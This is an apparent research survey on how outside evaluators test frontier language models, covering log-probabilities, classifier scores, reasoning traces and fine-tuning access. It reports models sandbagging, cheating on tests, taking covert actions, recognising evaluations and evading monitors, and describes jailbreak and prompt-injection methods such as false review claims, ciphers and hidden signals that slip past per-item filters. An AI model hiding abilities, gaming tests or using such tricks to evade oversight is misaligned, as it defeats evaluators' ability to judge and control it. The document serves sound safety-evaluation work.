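These forecasts make better use of a test with no failures than the 3/n bound does, because they account for how close each query came to failure. They still assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts when the kind of query changed, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting failures from many people trying similar things than from one person developing a new attack.

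### Work since then

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a query, however that answer is worded. The paper first shows that a single answer is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always picked the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

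To avoid taking so many samples, they steer the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample $k$ answers from that, and correct for the change:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $p$ is an answer's probability under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the unsafe model, and $h$ is 1 if a judge model rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely to give therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Steering requires access to the weights, but Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method might need only the output logits and the ability to write the start of an answer.

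They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone asks the same question in different words.

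Other 2026 work is further from use on frontier models. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a tiny model trained on children's stories would write something hard to read. They suggest combining such estimates with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the activations of small models to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Which method worked best depended on how much worse it was to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

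Some forecasts don't need log-probabilities. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the successes and failures of a few attempts per request to predict how often an attack will succeed after many attempts. The number of attempts can change which attack appears more effective. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but more successful after repeated attempts.

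*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests another alternative, in which a new model continues conversations from an earlier model's deployment. In six of nine categories, this predicted the rate of disallowed content better than deliberately difficult prompts did. Outside testers would need the developer's help to use this method, because they don't have those conversations.

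### Why a score makes search cheaper

A graded score helps an automated search for jailbreaks because the program can keep a change that raises the score and build on it. With only a yes or no, it can't tell which failed attempts came closer. A lock with ten dials of ten digits shows the difference. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief may have to try all ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 100 tries are enough. Searching for jailbreaks is harder than opening the clicking lock because the parts of a prompt affect one another.

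A tester without scores can send a prompt many times and count the successes to estimate its success rate. Telling a prompt that works once in 1,000 attempts from one that works once in 10,000 would take thousands of attempts with each. With log-probabilities, the tester can rank the two after running each once, using the probability of a particular answer as a proxy for success. This proxy can mislead, because a model that becomes more likely to open with "Sure" may still go on to refuse.

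Scores can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often, and 79% of the time when the results differed by a factor of more than 100.

UK AISI's Boundary Point attack showed that a classifier's yes-or-no decisions can be enough for a patient attacker. The attack took hundreds of thousands of queries. Access to scores might have reduced that number, but hiding them didn't make the classifiers safe.

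### Classifier scores in the government tests of 2025

Suppose the shop's classifier blocks every message that scores above 0.5. Customers whose messages score 0.98 and 0.52 see the same refusal. A red teamer who can see the scores knows that the message that scored 0.52 needs only a small change to get through.

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described how they had given this kind of information to testers from UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards agency NIST.

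According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes could see classifier scores in real time. They tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers and models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. Anthropic also gave them details of the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities and its list of prohibited requests.

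The testers found that some false annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the text, got past the classifiers entirely. Other attacks disguised harmful requests with ciphers or broke them into innocent-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built a system that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

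OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of safeguards against biological misuse in which UK AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitor for harm. That reasoning can show why a monitor flagged a message as well as whether it did. The document doesn't mention classifier scores. OpenAI also gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance and turned off the system that bans accounts. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some on universal jailbreaks and others on configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

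As far as OpenAI's account shows, CAISI found one of the most serious flaws without seeing any scores or monitors. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for the user, and later attacked the released product. CAISI combined two ordinary software vulnerabilities with hidden instructions to the agent, which let it take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

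These are the developers' own accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but adds no findings. NIST (2025) likewise refers readers to the companies' posts.

Neither company describes an experiment that varied the testers' access. To measure what the scores added, a developer would have to give two equally skilled teams the same time and show the scores to only one of them. Without that comparison, nobody can tell which flaws the testers would have found anyway. An outsider without the scores might well have tried a cipher or a false claim of human review.

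Anthropic's statement that scores speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities is still some evidence that they do, since a developer has commercial reasons to reveal less. OpenAI also says that the access made red teaming more efficient and that real attackers wouldn't have it. By the end of the project, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. But once someone has found such a jailbreak, anyone can use it without seeing a score.

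### Which APIs return log-probabilities

Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Dong (2025) explains in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that developers could see scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users have since reported losing log-probabilities on newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes an error message saying that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support the feature, although it had worked until that day. J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

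At OpenAI, access to log-probabilities depends on whether a user can turn reasoning off. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* gets them from those two models with reasoning off, and says the API doesn't support them for reasoning output. Another user, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reports getting them from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's current model guide says users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Sol, which probably rules out log-probabilities for that model.

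| Model | Log-probabilities through the API | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Yes, with reasoning off | User report |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes, up to 20 candidates per position, with reasoning off | User report |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No | User report |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Probably not | Inference from OpenAI's guide |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | User report |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews | No | Error message quoted by a user |
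| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | User report |

This evidence, mostly from forum posts, suggests that customers can get log-probabilities from some older models but often not from the newer ones that red teams most need to test. Either company could change its API without notice. A developer that withholds log-probabilities from the public to protect its model's design could still show logits to trusted researchers through a special research API, as Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023.

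## What raw reasoning traces add

Log-probabilities show how close a model came to giving a different answer, but not how it reached the answer it gave. The raw reasoning trace can show some of that process, but customers of closed models usually see only a summary of the trace.

Suppose a tester asks the shop's assistant which cleaners produce a toxic gas. The assistant writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, including one sentence about how much the question resembles a safety test, and then declines. A summary of that reasoning might mention only that the assistant weighed the risks, which is accurate but omits the sentence the tester most needs to see.

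Reading a trace and editing one are separate permissions. An evaluator who can edit the trace can, for example, delete a sentence about safety tests, have the model continue from the altered text, and see whether it still declines the request.

### The same failure for different reasons

Suppose a red team plants a security flaw in a program and asks a model to look for one, and the model reports that there isn't one. The reasoning trace can help the team find out why the model got it wrong.

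| What the trace contains | Likely explanation | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| Several serious attempts that misread the code | The model lacks the skill, at least with this prompt | Tries better prompts and tools before recording a failure |
| A decision that the request is dangerous, then a vague answer | Refusal | Repeats the test on a helpful-only model |
| A correct description of the flaw, then a decision to leave it out | Sandbagging | Stops trusting the model's other low scores |
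| Commands that fail because a tool is missing | A faulty test | Repairs the test and runs it again |

Charnock and colleagues write that a main benefit of trace access is that it helps evaluators distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from the real limits of a model's ability. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading traces.

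A big evaluation produces far more text than people can read, so evaluators usually have another model, called a monitor, flag suspicious traces for them to check. METR did this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Of the 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, staff read 30 and ran a monitor based on GPT-5 on the other 51. The monitor flagged seven for sandbagging, but all seven were false alarms. In earlier tests, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it did equally well here, finding no sandbagging in 51 transcripts gives a 95% upper limit of about 7% on the rate of sandbagging in similar runs, which is why METR drew no confident conclusion from such a small sample.

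Traces can also cast doubt on a success, for example by showing that a model passed a programming test by finding the expected answers and copying them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. METR also found that AI systems that cheated knew their users wouldn't want them to, which would be hard to establish from the finished code.

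Testers can catch a lot of cheating without traces, though. METR found 14 cases among 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and most of those runs can't have had visible reasoning, since METR had only 81 transcripts that included it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting the 14 cases as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

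METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR had raw traces for this evaluation but doesn't say how much of the cheating the traces revealed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A tester could probably have seen this from the model's actions alone.

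Finally, a trace may show that the model thinks it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which studied whether four models would sabotage safety research. They had the full reasoning of three Claude models but not of GPT-5, so they could compare what all four did but had much less evidence of why GPT-5 acted as it did.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

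The GPT-5 system card describes METR's August 2025 evaluation of the model, which combined reasoning traces with other evidence. OpenAI gave METR traces for some of the tests, along with the background information it asked for. Over three weeks, METR considered whether GPT-5 could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, seriously mislead them about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or copy itself and keep running outside human control. It judged all of these unlikely.

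GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, in line with the trend for earlier models. This result is reassuring only if the measurement is roughly right, so METR had to consider other explanations for it.

| Other explanation | What METR could check | What it took on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 underperformed on purpose | A monitor found no clear evidence of this in 789 runs | OpenAI had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning, and saw no particular reason why its traces would be harder to monitor than METR assumed |
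| Training had suppressed the relevant abilities | Little | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed them |
| METR had failed to get the model's best work | On at least seven tasks, METR was confident that GPT-5's failures were genuine | OpenAI knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |
| Cheating had raised the score | AI review of the reasoning caught many cases | Nothing |
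| OpenAI had evidence that pointed the other way | Little | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's main results |

The monitor for the 789 runs was based on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. If it was as sensitive as METR's later monitor, and the runs were independent, the clean result puts an upper limit of about 0.5% on the share of similar runs that involve sandbagging. But this limit covers only sandbagging that the tested model wrote about in its reasoning.

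METR's staff also read some traces themselves. They found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. It recognised a METR task called "Fix Embedding" in one run, but guessed the wrong test or organisation in others. METR hadn't taken rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so it accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation that way. But it thought that doing so undetected was probably well beyond current models.

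The value of the traces depended on OpenAI's assurances about them. If a developer has trained a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its traces, a clean trace is much weaker evidence, and an evaluator can't tell from the trace whether that happened. METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than in earlier pre-release evaluations. Three months later, it used a similar list of assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and stated that it was assuming they were true and had not independently verified them.

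### How stated suspicion spoiled a clean result

In January 2026 Apollo Research tested two pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary tests found no "egregious misalignment", according to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026). But Igor Ivanov reported on the forum LessWrong that Apollo gave the model's high evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. Apollo later listed Opus 4.6 among the models that had speculated in their reasoning about being tested.

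Testers who saw only the model's actions would probably have reported that it behaved well. The model's stated suspicion that it was being tested made that result inconclusive. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model is misaligned, but the model recognises most of their tests and behaves well in them, so the tests would reveal misalignment only one time in ten. A clean result would then lower the chance only to about 28%. If the tests would reveal misalignment half the time, a clean result would lower it to about 18%.

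Anthropic had more evidence than Apollo did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Opus 4.6 well aligned, and draws on tests of the model's behaviour, trial use inside and outside the company, a review of training data and experiments on the model's internals.

### Editing a trace to test for cause and effect

Reading traces is a poor way to find out whether a model that writes about being tested behaves better because of it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported that the model was less likely to mention being evaluated in runs where it took covert actions, such as sending false measurements to an auditor. This looked like some evidence that it behaved better when it suspected a test.

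Apollo then repeated the analysis with improved graders and stopped regarding the pattern as clear evidence. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of runs and recognised a test of its alignment in 14%. Covert actions were less common in runs where it recognised an alignment test, but the difference came from the mix of test scenarios. Within most scenarios, awareness and covert action had no significant relationship, and in one, covert action was more common when the model showed awareness.

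For example, suppose testers run two scenarios 1,000 times each. One is obviously a test, so the model mentions testing in 800 runs, and it acts covertly in 2% of runs whether it mentions testing or not. The other is realistic and tempting, and the model mentions testing in 100 runs and acts covertly in 20%, again whether it mentions testing or not. If the testers pool the results, they find covert action in 4% of the runs that mention testing and about 17% of those that don't. Awareness of testing then seems to have a large effect on covert action, although it has none in either scenario.

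An evaluator can check whether a model's reasoning about being tested affects how often it acts covertly. The evaluator removes that reasoning from traces that contain it, lets the model continue, and compares the rate of covert action with and without the passage. Adding such a passage to other traces tests the effect in the opposite direction.

Schoen and others at Apollo and OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind. Apollo Research reports that the model was OpenAI's o3 and that its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

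This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers made the change themselves. One edit made o3 behave worse and the other made it behave better, which would be hard to explain if the edits had only disturbed the model by leaving it with unnatural text. The size of the effect is less certain, because o3 might still have recognised the test after the researchers removed the words that said so. The experiment would then have measured the effect of writing the suspicion down, not the full effect of having it. Most of the misbehaviour also remained when the researchers inserted passages that mentioned a test.

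An ordinary API customer can't run this experiment on a closed model, because the customer receives only a summary of the reasoning and has no full trace to edit. Read access to the full trace wouldn't be enough either, because the evaluator must also be able to send back an edited version and have the model continue from it as its own reasoning. A customer could write in the prompt that the situation is real, but the model might still treat it as a test, and the reassurance might even make that more likely. Whoever runs an open-weight model such as gpt-oss controls the text it continues from and can edit the trace at any point.

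### What a trace can leave out

A trace contains only the reasoning that the model wrote out. It may leave out something that strongly influenced the answer, as with the evaluation awareness that Anthropic's researchers found only in activations.

This makes it hard to interpret a change in what models write. Forkast, a news site, reports that in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in 16% of samples that it was in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many and write about them less. Overall, Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) than the comparison models.

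METR faced a similar problem with Sol but was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported the model's fairly overt cheating and concealment of misbehaviour. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, helped by its policy of not training against the trace. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

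In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, but said the results showed the importance of developing ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the trace.

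Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this alarmed them. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

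An incomplete trace can still be informative, particularly about behaviour that requires a lot of reasoning. METR gave models questions they couldn't realistically answer without a clue, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the trace when a model had used the clue. METR reports that when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, its trace almost always contained enough for the monitor to tell. A model may be able to copy a given answer without writing about it, but carrying out a complicated plan without written reasoning is harder. OpenAI likewise thinks the risk of Astra evading its monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

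OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 24 environments and compared monitors that saw different parts of the model's work. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, and they generally did better as the reasoning got longer. The score counted both false alarms and missed cases, so a monitor couldn't do well by flagging everything.

A tester can learn more from an incomplete trace that incriminates the model than from one that looks clean. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model sandbagged in a given run, that a sandbagging model reveals this in its trace 60% of the time, and that the tester wrongly sees signs of sandbagging in 1% of honest runs. An incriminating trace then raises the probability of sandbagging to about 87%, and a clean one lowers it to about 4%. If a less monitorable model reveals its sandbagging only 20% of the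 time, an incriminating trace still raises the probability to about 69%, but a clean one lowers it only to about 8%.

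## What fine-tuning access adds

A tester who suspects that a model is performing below its ability, but finds no sign of this in its reasoning trace, can train the model to do the task and see whether its score rises. A few examples of good answers may be enough to stop a model from refusing chemistry questions it is able to answer, whereas teaching chemistry to a model without that ability would take a great deal of data. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so it works only if the tester finds words that get around whatever is suppressing the ability.

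*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't, because the prompt would then supply the ability. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that elicits it.

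### Three kinds of training

In supervised fine-tuning, the tester supplies questions $x$ with good answers $y$, and training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(x,y)}\ln P(y\mid x)$$

This makes the supplied answers more likely. The tester needs a person or another model that can already do the task.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score answers. The model writes its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

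$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from them. If a model gets a question right once in 1,000 attempts and the algorithm samples eight answers at a time, more than 99% of the groups will contain no correct answer.

A custom loss lets testers define what training optimizes. For example, they could train a model to match another model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than the text alone.

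Filters on the training data can also limit what evaluators learn from fine-tuning. According to Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, OpenAI's public interface rejects a dataset if too many of its examples violate the company's policies. An evaluator who wants to stop a model from refusing questions about toxic gases may have to upload answers about toxic gases, which such a filter should block. A filtered interface is therefore suitable for testing what customers could do to a model, but measuring the model's capabilities may require an interface without that filter.

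### Abilities locked behind a password

Nobody knows the full extent of an ordinary model's abilities, so it is hard to tell whether an elicitation method has found all of them. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models of about 7 billion weights to perform as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

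On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. Training on demonstrations worked less well when the model had to explain what was wrong with code, probably because it couldn't imitate the demonstrations closely.

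RL recovered most of the hidden ability to write and criticise code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely gave correct answers.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods on password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, supervised fine-tuning, and training a model not to refuse. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

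These locks may be easier to break than anything a model would develop by itself, because Greenblatt and colleagues added most of them by fine-tuning models that were already trained. When they trained tiny models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data. They also made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks, so their results don't show how fine-tuning compares with skilled prompting.

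### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Jang and colleagues studied a harder case they call exploration hacking, in which a model avoids good answers during RL so that training has nothing to reinforce. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, to do this.

One version tried to answer multiple-choice biology questions wrongly. RL raised its score from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to over 50%. Another version followed a fixed rule that ignored the question's content, and its score didn't rise. A fixed rule tends to produce the same answer every time, so all the answers in a group earn the same reward and RL has no better answer to reinforce.

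In a coding experiment, one model passed about 65% of tests normally but only about 20% when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. RL failed to raise the lower score. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on the model's own attempts, quickly undid this resistance. Training on successful answers from a smaller model raised the score to the normal level.

An evaluator who can use only RL might therefore mistake a model's resistance for inability. But supervised fine-tuning needs correct answers, and for the most dangerous abilities, nobody may have them. Jang and colleagues suggest using weaker models' answers or answers to easier tasks, an approach they partly tested in the coding experiment.

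The researchers had to train this behaviour into their models, and a monitor that saw only the outputs could tell those models from honest but weaker ones. Some of the frontier models they tested without such training reasoned about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training, but were less inclined to act on that reasoning.

### The sandbagging game

UK AISI's auditing game comes closer to the position of an outside evaluator, who doesn't know which models are hiding something. Taylor and colleagues describe a red team of three or four people who prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%, and support its accusations with readable evidence.

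The blue team had the weights of all five models and could change any input, including the system prompt. It could also compare the models with a small Llama model that it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on activations. In the second phase, it had 80 person-hours and could also train the models, using up to 16 demonstrations per test from a Claude model.

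| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A large Llama that imitated a smaller one across many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A large Llama that underperformed only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
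| Yew | An honest copy of the small Llama, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The rules encouraged the blue team to exaggerate its confidence, but its verdicts in the first phase were bad even allowing for that. It concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. The red team had used a custom loss to make Cedar match the smaller model's probabilities, so Cedar's mistakes looked genuine. The blue team was most suspicious of Yew, which was actually the trusted reference model.

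Prompting badly misled the blue team. The team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and the honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers. The one correct verdict came after prompting raised Oak's hacking score by 8 percentage points. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

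In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct answer from a test. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, which exposed it. But the team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking tasks. It trained Oak on other tests, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly stopped suspecting it. When the researchers tried a hacking demonstration after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points. They think the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew if it had finished the training.

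Baobab would have been difficult to clear of sandbagging even with more time, because one demonstration raised its score on hard science questions by 10 points. Training models not to refuse harmful requests had unlocked hidden abilities in earlier research, but here it did not raise either sandbagger's scores and lowered most of them.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend that developers train models on the test tasks for now. This is sensible advice for measuring a dangerous ability, because a tester who gets the model's best performance doesn't need to know why the first score was low. But a higher score after training doesn't show whether the model was deceiving its evaluators, since training may raise an honest model's score too.

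The game involved one blue team and two sandbagging models built from the same Llama model, so its results can't be used to estimate a detection rate. The red team also trained the sandbagging in directly, as a dishonest developer might. A model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or might resist the training.

Two papers from October 2026 address parts of this problem, though neither repeats the game on stronger models. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that uses fine-tuning to examine the motives of Kimi K2.6. The researchers train the model on invented documents about a world in which models that score highly on a test undergo further training that damages their abilities. They then check whether it chooses to give wrong answers. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns models that scan code for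 security flaws but withhold the ones that are hard to find. It assumes that the overseers already suspect sandbagging and want to recover what the model knows.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A higher score after training doesn't necessarily show that the model had the ability before. In the auditing game, most of the models won or drew at tic-tac-toe almost every time after training on one winning game. The opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had just seen.

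Testing on new problems rules out this kind of memorisation, but fine-tuning may still have taught the model the skill. Testers can make this less likely by limiting the training data. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement on unrelated programming problems after training on it suggests that the model already had the skill.

If a task needs more training examples, a weaker model can generate them. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, and the locked models then outperformed Llama 7B. They can't have copied the extra accuracy from Llama 7B's answers. But they often remained far below the level they reached with the password, so their accuracy after this training is only a lower bound on the hidden ability.

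Red teamers can also give an honest model the same training as a control. Suppose a suspect model improves from 40% to 70%, while an honest model of similar ability improves from 40% to 50%. If the training teaches both models the same amount, teaching accounts for 10 points of the suspect model's improvement and leaves 20 unexplained. That assumption is doubtful, because honest models in the game responded differently to the same training. A frontier model may also have no honest counterpart of similar ability.

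With a password-locked model, red teamers can measure the hidden ability directly by entering the password and seeing how much the score rises. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, but training raised it by 35, so at least 22 points of the training gain can't be ability that the password unlocked. A red teamer who saw only the training gain would correctly conclude that Oak was underperforming, but would greatly overestimate by how much.

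Whether fine-tuning reveals a dangerous ability or creates it matters more or less depending on who might misuse the model. It makes little difference for someone who steals the weights, because a thief can train the model too. Customers who can only send prompts can't use an ability that the red team's fine-tuning created, but one of them might find a prompt that unlocks an ability already hidden in the model.

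### The worst case for an open-weight model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, and the developer can't take it back. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained the larger of its two versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing time who could collect specialist data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, first to remove refusals and then to improve the model's performance in each field with tools such as a web browser.

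On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and scored lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, usually by a small margin. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

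Fine-tuning made almost no difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and abandoning promising approaches. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. No version of the model completed any of the larger simulated network attacks without hints.

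Fine-tuning therefore added most where safety training was hiding an ability. Without a good jailbreak, a prompt-only test of the released model could have badly understated its knowledge of biology. The same test would have given a roughly accurate measure of its hacking ability.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI considers that a model at that level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, although SecureBio's tests provide a partial check.

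The study's main weaknesses could bias its results in opposite directions. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss would add. But it used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each one adds little.

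### Fine-tuning as a way past the safeguards

Customers can fine-tune a model without having its weights if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. According to Davies and colleagues, at the beginning of 2025 OpenAI and Google offered this through their own APIs, and Amazon's cloud platform offered it for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Those models are now several generations old, so a red team has to check whether customers can fine-tune the model it is testing.

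Developers can screen the examples that customers upload and the answers that the fine-tuned model gives. Davies and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, show why this fails if the filter checks each item separately. If two people agree that "Good morning" means yes and "Hello" means no, someone who reads their messages one at a time will see only polite greetings. A language model can likewise learn to attach a secret meaning to its choice among ordinary replies.

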